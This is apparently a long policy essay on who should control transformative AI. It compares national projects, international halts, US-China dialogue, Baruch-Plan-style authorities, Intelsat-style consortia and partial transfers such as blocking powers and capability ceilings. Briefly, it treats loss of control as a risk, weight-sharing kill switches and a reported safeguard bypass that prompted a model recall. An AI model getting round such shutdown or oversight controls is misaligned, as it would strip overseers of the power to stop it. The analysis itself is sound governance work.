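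To succeed, the project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome any hardware or software limits, and build aligned systems. It would also have to turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage and prevent anyone at home from using the system to seize power. If each of these seven tasks independently had an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all of them would be about 21%. That figure is only an illustration, and the tasks are not independent, since a long lead would make several of them easier.

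Some of the tasks also conflict, because staying ahead favours speed while avoiding misalignment takes time. Worse, a decisive advantage over China is the outcome that China would take the greatest risks to prevent, so the case for attacking the project would grow stronger as it neared completion.

They rate four kinds of risk under each future. "Lock-in" means the world becomes stuck with harmful conditions, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

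| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher want governments to first build an "off switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. Governments would then use it to halt the most advanced development until researchers could show that continuing was safe, which might take decades. They argue that even people who doubt the danger should want this ability, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists and reduce tension between states.

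The low war risk in their first row is partly an assumption. A halt that every major power accepts would be peaceful, but getting them to accept it might not be, and enforcing it against a state that cheated would not be. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary halts are implausible because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger them and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement. Their ratings are a stronger argument against a unilateral national project than for the feasibility of a halt.

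They also call the light-regulation future that some companies want "extremely unsafe". A halt would require every government involved to have authority over its own developers.

### A deal only states could make

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to use that authority together. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, calls for the two countries to pause frontier AI research temporarily while the industry works out how to develop it safely. Semafor describes the pause as lasting a couple of years, with elaborate measures to prevent cheating. People would keep using existing AI, and the group still expects unprecedented economic growth. Semafor's columnist liked the optimism about growth but thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" about world leaders putting aside politics and greed.

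He may be right about the politics, but Plan A identifies something no company can do alone. Anthropic cannot send inspectors into a Chinese data centre, promise Beijing that OpenAI will stop, or offer concessions on trade and chips. A Chinese developer could not accept a deal without its government's approval. An agreement among American companies might slow them all, but it would not bind anyone in China, and it could break antitrust law unless the government sponsored it.

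A state could also check whether the other side was keeping its promises. Large data centres are visible to satellites, and inspectors could count the chips inside and leave tamper-evident cameras to confirm that nobody moved them. Hendrycks and colleagues say that chips could calculate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach known landmarks. They also suggest, more speculatively, that an AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, so neither country would have to show its secrets to the other's experts. Such checks matter because promises alone have failed before. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and secretly expanded its programme.

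The US government could offer China a verified pause without owning the system. It would need the power to stop a training run and to admit foreign inspectors, and Congress could grant both while companies kept their weights. Ownership would make it easier to stop a project, because a president could halt one under his own direction with an order, while stopping several private developers would probably take new legislation. But any country would be very reluctant to let foreign inspectors into a secret government programme, especially if its armed forces were using the system. A state that wants a deal is probably better off with strong legal powers over its developers than with custody of their systems.

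### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have already begun talking about AI without a handover of control. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and on 24 September 2026 Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held a new dialogue. President Trump did not sound eager for results. On the day of his talks with President Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

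At the summit, the two countries nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to have a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange is due by November according to the White House, and in November according to China's State Council. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the countries also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

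A channel like this addresses the danger that one country will mistake the other's accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for it to work, each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected them to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

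In a speech reported on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were establishing a channel for dialogue on AI, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the separate round of talks promised for November took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, a clear change from his position in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The two leaders had also met Vladimir Putin, and the three agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

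Bessent was more specific, saying both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person taking part. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's official news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account. Its *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports no agreement on military AI, only Xi's view that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's risks and keep AI under human control.

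If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes further than the one President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But almost any operation involves a person somewhere, so an army could comply while leaving most of the choices to machines. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human participation is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

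On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the summit brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

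The two governments have published nothing that limits what either country may train, so they are a long way from Plan A. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. One reason, in his view, is that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, a problem that a handover could aggravate. A merged American project with a growing lead might persuade Beijing to bargain before it was too late, or to abandon talks and put everything into its own programme. The record so far gives little basis for predicting which.

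## Could a coalition or an international body take control instead?

A body that belonged to several countries, or to all of them, might alarm rivals less than an American government project would. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed putting nuclear technology under an international authority, but it could not agree on terms with the Soviet Union.

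### The Baruch Plan

Scientists began asking for international control of the atomic bomb before anyone had used it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the danger of an arms race with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Early in 1946 Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, led a group of consultants who wrote a detailed plan for the State Department. Bernard Baruch, the first American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, altered the plan and presented it to the commission on 14 June.

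In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work, such as operating research reactors, under licence. Baruch thought this arrangement would make cheating easier to spot, because inspectors who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would not need to ask what it was for. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in nuclear science, since otherwise it might fail to recognise misuse.

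The plan's weak point was enforcement. Baruch estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, so punishment had to be fast. But under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto it. Baruch insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how only when the system of control was working and penalties were in place. Until then it would share just enough information for the others to understand the proposal. Surveying the world's uranium was to be one of the Authority's first tasks, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors while the Americans still had the bomb.

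Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, quotes his plan to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks. Countries would have had three months after ratification to do so, with controls to be arranged later. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. In later debates its diplomats objected that the Authority would be a trust dominated by the United States, which could always count on a majority.

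The commission adopted the American principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the vote only sent a report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in 1948, by 40 votes to 6. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), created five years later, inspects civilian nuclear sites but has no monopoly. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post, concludes that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

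### What the failure says about AI

The failure of the 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy is weak evidence that such control of a decisive technology is impossible, because neither side put much faith in the plan. Researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the episode, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". American-Soviet relations had been getting worse since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. The episode is also only one case, and a different president or a less hostile year might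 have changed the result.

AI would worsen the quarrel over who should disarm first. Suppose the United States offered China a Baruch-style deal. China would stop training large models and admit inspectors, while the United States kept its best model until the controls worked. In the reverse order, the Americans would have to delete their model's weights first. Inspectors can count bombs and weigh plutonium, but nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. Each government would therefore have more reason than Truman and Stalin had to doubt the other's compliance.

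Zaidi and Dafoe list other reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies build it, its methods are widely known, and its dangers are less obvious than a destroyed city. More nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but nobody knows of a similar point at which more powerful AI stops being useful.

The main thing that makes AI easier to control than nuclear technology is that its supply chain depends on fewer companies. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. A group of countries that controlled those companies could enforce many restrictions without Russia or China, which nobody could do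 with uranium.

The 1957 compromise has done better than Baruch's contemporaries might have expected, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But the countries that already had the bomb kept it. An equivalent for AI would let the leading developers, or their governments, keep their systems while it inspected everyone else. That might be worth having, but it would not help a company that wants someone else to take over its system.

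### A single world laboratory

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the closest AI counterpart to Baruch's Authority. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Member states would make cloud companies block any training run above a fixed amount of computation, and would refuse advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

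They suggested capping training runs at 10²⁴ operations. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, took about twenty times as many, so the cap would have barred companies from training another model of that size. They would also lower the cap as researchers learned to do more with less computation. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

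Inside the consortium, researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would move on to slightly more capable models only if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would have no internet connection. Scientists would work in separate compartments, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with the United States and China.

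Any country could join and share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. But wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, so many countries would take part in the ban and only a few in the most sensitive research. This makes sense for security, but most members would have to trust work they could not see.

The proposal gives no voting rule, timetable or method for acquiring the companies' existing models, and it deliberately leaves political feasibility aside. The missing voting rule matters most. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, says the plan would give the world democratic oversight of AI, but a consortium with one vote per country would be very different from one in which the United States had a majority.

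People often describe a shared AI laboratory as a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre near Geneva. CERN has operated for seventy years, so its design is easier to judge than that of a proposed body. Member states contribute roughly according to national income, and each has one vote. They founded it because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one small country, just as training runs have become too expensive for universities and start-ups. The founding states signed CERN's convention in 1953, it came into force the next year, and the first accelerator started in 1957.

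CERN also avoids the hardest parts of the problem. It has no need to stop others from building accelerators, and nobody gains much by stealing from it. Its convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results, but frontier AI has obvious military uses, and publishing the weights would defeat the purpose of guarding them. Belfield concludes that a shared AI project including both the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable. Frontier AI also costs far more. CERN spends about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, only a little more than Anthropic pays SpaceX for computers each month.

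### The satellite model

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose a less familiar precedent, Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran the world's communications satellites. It interests them because the United States chose to share the network even though it had the technology to build it alone.

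The US government wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements. American officials kept the talks away from the UN because they feared Soviet delays and a demand for one vote per country.

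Votes depended on how much each country expected to use the network, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico counted too, which raised the American share. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share fell as new members joined, but the rules kept it from dropping below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American support.

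It could not make every decision alone, though. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If members still disagreed after 60 days about the budget, launches or certain other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay such decisions but not block them. In practice, members settled most questions unanimously.

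In exchange for these terms, the Americans promised to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40% and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. The Americans had expected this. They cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite, and were willing to lose influence later.

An AI project could copy the bargain, but the allies would get less from it. Satellites kept wearing out, so members who gained influence in 1973 could shape the next generation. If the project built a transformative system during the interim period, the United States would hold a majority when the project decided what to train into the system and when to release it. Giving the allies a larger vote ten years later might be too late to change much.

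### MacAskill's design for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by MacAskill, turns the model into a draft treaty. He calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight would share 15%. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10%, and investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would follow ownership, but only countries could vote.

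A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States would usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into a model or whether to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. On paper, the founders' combined 67% is just enough to meet the first condition. Under the second, any four founders could block a major decision, however few shares they owned. New Zealand's agreement would count as much as the United States', which would give the smaller members more protection than their 15% alone would.

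MacAskill also wants to prevent the United States from taking over. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut them all down. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them so that unlocking them would take at least six founders. In the standard cryptographic method for sharing a key like this, a computer picks a polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and gives each founder a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while five points leave every possible key equally likely.

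The encryption plan protects stored model weights better than a running model. To run the model, the project has to decrypt the weights inside a data centre, where whoever controls the building could try to copy them or disconnect the shutdown switch. MacAskill qualifies the plan with "if technically feasible".

He expects the project to hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build the models, and to pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would speed up AI, which he accepts because a project with a long lead could stop at dangerous moments without being overtaken. Anyone who doubts that the members would stop has reason to object to this tradeoff.

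A reader commenting on an online posting of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* doubted that a multinational project could keep the technology from spreading at all. Intelsat never had to stop satellite technology from spreading. The Soviet Union set up a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971 without harming Intelsat, but a competing AI project could bring back the race that the treaty was meant to end. The Chinese government might well see a project with an American majority much as Soviet diplomats saw Baruch's Authority. MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would not agree to that.

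### The allied partnership

Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allied countries get different levels of access depending on what they pay. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The partnership would put its computing clusters in the United States, and American agencies would run security. Belfield considered giving every country one vote, requiring consensus, or weighting votes by contribution, as the International Monetary Fund does. He thought each risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Allies could still object or withdraw, and withdrawal would be a serious threat because the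 Netherlands and Taiwan supply equipment and chips that the United States cannot yet replace.

He proposes that the governments agree on a pilot, run it, increase spending if it works, bring in the remaining company projects and finally make agreements with adversaries. The pilot would have to order a future generation of chips, since customers would already have bought the current one. Building this and the related institutions might take years or decades.

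| Design | Ownership | Voting | Host | Enforcement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The consortium | No rule proposed | A neutral country such as Singapore | Worldwide cap on training, and chip controls | No estimate |
| CERN-like laboratory | Member states together | One vote each | One or two members | None | CERN's convention took effect in about a year, and its first machine ran three years later |
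| Intelsat for AI | Shareholders, with the key to the weights split among founders | 52% American, with two-thirds rules for major decisions | Half the data centres in the US | Members ban outside frontier training, and countries that refuse lose AI trade | Intelsat took two years to agree |
| Allied partnership | Governments and companies together | Washington decides after consulting allies | United States | Refusing advanced chips to outsiders | Years or decades |

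The partnership would compete with the single national project and with the companies as they are now. Belfield ranked all three on seven properties, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Property | Company projects | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
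| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

By these rankings, a company that hands its system to its own government improves safety, security and legitimacy but makes a race, a war and political misuse more likely. The allied partnership ranks above the company on everything except feasibility. Belfield reasons that several governments would demand explanations before a risky step, and that so many partners would make it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret.

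These are one researcher's judgements, and a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. Avoiding a race and staying peaceful overlap, so the table counts some of the partnership's advantages twice. A bigger problem is that the high marks for legitimacy and resistance to misuse assume that allies can restrain the United States, whereas he expects them to have no formal decision rights, unlike MacAskill's founders, who could at least block a deployment. If the allies could only complain or leave, the partnership would look much more like the national project, especially once the system existed and Washington no longer needed their chips.

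### No existing body could take it

None of these designs exists today. A recipient has to be able to accept the system legally, guard it against hostile states, and run it. Existing international bodies can do parts of this, usually with a host country's help. For example, the IAEA owns a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which Kazakhstan stores and guards. Countries can buy from it if their normal supply of reactor fuel fails. The agency approved the reserve in 2010 and had the uranium in place in 2019. So an international body can have custody of sensitive material, but this uranium cannot make a bomb without much more enrichment, and unlike a transformative AI system, it does not need thousands of engineers and a gigawatt of power.

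The UN has produced talks and texts about AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on regulating AI, which is not binding and excludes military uses. Later that year its members agreed a Global Digital Compact that did not mention an AI agency, although the secretary-general had shown early enthusiasm for one. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) concludes that there is no political appetite for anything nearly as elaborate as the IAEA. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue among governments. The panel can summarize the evidence for governments, but it cannot inspect companies and has no facilities for holding a model.

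The international network of AI safety institutes has more technical skill. Its members, which include the British and American institutes, have tested models together and compared methods. Belfield hopes it could grow into an inspection agency like the IAIA that Karnofsky imagines. But it has no treaty and no power to demand access to a model, and it depends on its members' budgets. The American institute's budget is still only about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

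The most ambitious recent proposal comes from Britain, which leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that he wanted G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four principles. People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit.

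Burnham was responding to a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute warned that AI companies were getting closer to building new models without human involvement. The institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act. The institute plans to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and he has offered its experts to help evaluate companies' models.

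The compact would at most make all large developers follow similar rules. It would not take over anyone's system, and it does not aim to stop development. It is still only a British proposal, according to *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Trump's announcement of guardrails with Xi makes that somewhat more likely than it looked in September. Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks fail, Britain could reach the end of 2027 with neither an agreement nor a law.

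### What a developer could do now

If an American developer decided in December 2026 that its most powerful system should belong to several countries, it would have to start with the US government, which could stop it from sending the weights abroad. It could then look for a few willing governments, as Intelsat's founders did. MacAskill suggests that other democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States, so that they bargain together. A public offer from a developer would give such a coalition a specific proposal to discuss.

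The new body could start work without knowing how to build AI. The developer could run the system under contract, as COMSAT managed Intelsat's satellites for about 15 years, with its staff and rented computers in place. The members would own the weights, a host government would guard the site, and a board of governments would make the major decisions. As with a national contract, the governments would depend on the developer to explain its system, but the British institute's testers could help the board check those explanations.

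Payment need not be an obstacle either, because the developer could exchange its system for shares in the project. That would be easier to justify to a Delaware court than a gift. MacAskill's draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members. Anthropic, valued at almost $2 trillion in November, would qualify, though its shares in the project would carry no votes.

The cost to governments depends on how quickly AI grows. If the project needed only as much computing as Anthropic's SpaceX contract provides, it would pay $15 billion a year. The eight smaller founders' combined 15 per cent share would be $2.25 billion, or about $280 million each, which most of them could afford. But MacAskill expects that on current trends the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Each smaller founder would then owe almost $19 billion for that run alone,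 and some would surely drop out.

Time is a more immediate difficulty. Intelsat took two years to go from an American law to a signed agreement, even though the American government was eager to move. On the same schedule, an AI agreement would be signed at the end of 2028, and today's best model would be obsolete by then. The developer would therefore have to offer a future system. It would also have to set more precise conditions than OpenAI's assist clause does, and name someone else to judge whether the recipient met them. MacAskill thinks a shock could change politics quickly, which is his main reason for drafting a treaty in advance.

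Even if a coalition were willing to take over one company's system, other companies would continue developing theirs. Under MacAskill's proposal, member countries would therefore ban frontier training outside the project, which would make the handover compulsory for every other developer. Without the ban, the new body would be one more competitor, and it would have to consult nine governments before any major decision.

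## What could a developer transfer short of full control?

An international project would take years to set up, but a developer could give up part of its authority within weeks. In autumn 2026, company leaders proposed several ways of doing this, and the White House proposed another.

| Instrument | What moves | Who can overrule whom | Can anyone undo it? | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government shareholding | A share of profits, sometimes votes | Nobody, unless the shares carry a veto | Yes, the government can sell | At Intel, but only talks with OpenAI |
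| Power to block training or release | The right to proceed | An agency overrules the company, and courts can overrule the agency | Congress can repeal it, but the company cannot withdraw | Proposed, though officials improvised a version in June 2026 |
| Shared ceiling on capability | The right to build beyond a set level | Its proposers have not said | They expect the ceiling to rise over time | Proposed |
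| Embedded evaluators | Information | Nobody, but evaluators can publish | The company can end the arrangement | At Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised it |
| White House accord | Nothing to the state | A board committee oversees the company's own staff | Any company can walk away | Since September 2026 |
| Split key to the weights | The power to run the model | Enough key-holders together can stop the rest | Yes, unless someone kept a copy | Inside companies only |

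### Shares for the government

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 9.9% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The money came from grants Intel had already won, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In July 2026 reports emerged that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake so that Americans would share in the gains from AI. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has since sought, that stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each American. When TIME asked Trump whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might". A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the administration.

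A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government money but almost no control, since 5% is too little to win a shareholder vote. The government could still sue OpenAI's directors over how they balance profit against the public benefit, which requires a 2% stake, unless it gave up that right in the deal.

Two other features of recent deals would do more. One is the warrant that Intel also gave the government, a right to buy another 5% of the company cheaply, but only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. A developer could issue a warrant that took effect if it released a model that outside testers had rejected. The company would still decide what to release, but a bad decision would cost it heavily. The other is the "golden share" that the president received in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel. It lets him veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.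 A golden share in an AI company could include a veto over releases without needing an act of Congress, though it would bind only that company.

Owning shares also gives the regulator a reason to be lenient. If blocking a release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with a 5% stake would lose $7 billion. The US government could absorb that loss, but might find it harder to explain to voters who had been promised a dividend.

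Shares are easy to give back. The government sold its last shares in the carmaker General Motors (GM) in 2013, after losing roughly $10 billion on the rescue. A government can also control a company without owning it. In March 2009, before the government held any GM shares, the Obama administration required GM's chief executive to resign as a condition of more loans.

### A power to stop training or release

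In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Models that failed mandatory tests would have their release "blocked or reversed" (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei extended the idea to work inside the company. His five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier.

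InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's head under which a company would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests. If a model's abilities exceeded set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match, the government could block its training or its use. A company that followed every rule would still be liable for harm it caused, and states could pass stricter laws.

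The newest part is the speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build the next one. An agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which exempts safety work.

How much a waiting period would slow a company depends on how often it builds a new model. Suppose a new generation arrives every 180 days. A 14-day wait takes up 8% of that cycle, a 60-day wait a third, and a 90-day wait half. The company could use its older models in the meantime, so its research would slow by less than these shares. But if a new generation arrived every 90 days, a 90-day wait would prevent any model from helping to build its immediate successor.

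The US government has already stopped a model without any such law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers, Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic replied that a narrow way around its safeguards was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Trump's order earlier that month had disclaimed any licensing regime, but the administration then moved towards one, according to Investor.bg's *Спирането на модела на Anthropic бележи обрат в САЩ*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg report. So the government can already stop a release on short notice, with no published test. Amodei's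 outline would make that power stronger but also more predictable, which may be part of its appeal to a company.

His preferred model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shows a weakness of the approach. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing employees to certify the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and American officials were among the last to ground the model. An AI agency as small as today's testing centre would depend on the companies at least as much.

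According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The Pentagon dispute gives this objection some force, because a judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Officials willing to do that could also use a blocking power against a company they disliked. Congress could reduce the danger by giving the power to an independent agency, publishing its limits in advance, and letting companies appeal to a court within days.

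None of Amodei's outline was law at the start of December. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the administration has so far preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised in September. Congress may become more receptive when Democrats take control in January 2027, and the Bulgarian news site Actualno links the timing of Amodei's essay to the change of control. The White House's Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at the beginning of February, 120 days after 4 October.

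### A ceiling on capability

On the same day as Amodei's outline, Altman and Brockman made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei would slow development until safeguards catch up. Altman and Brockman would also limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, but it could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can tell what a model is doing and why.

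They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which they call their closest approximation to a model's IQ. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each next word, or piece of a word. If it gives the words that actually appear the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The cube root of their product is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the ceiling on intelligence would correspond to a minimum perplexity.

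Perplexity takes little compute to measure and tends to track general ability as models grow, but it would be hard to base a legal limit on it. The score depends on the test text, so an enforcer would need a shared test set that no company had trained on. Perplexity also mostly reflects the first stage of training. Later training on particular tasks, and tools such as a web browser, can make a model far more useful without improving its perplexity, so a company at the limit could put all its effort into these improvements. Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help, but they don't say which ones or how much each would count.

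The proposal also has no enforcer for the limit. It leaves the final question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence to "society", and on X Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Until somebody names an enforcer, OpenAI gives up no decision rights. It has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, which gives rivals and officials some new information.

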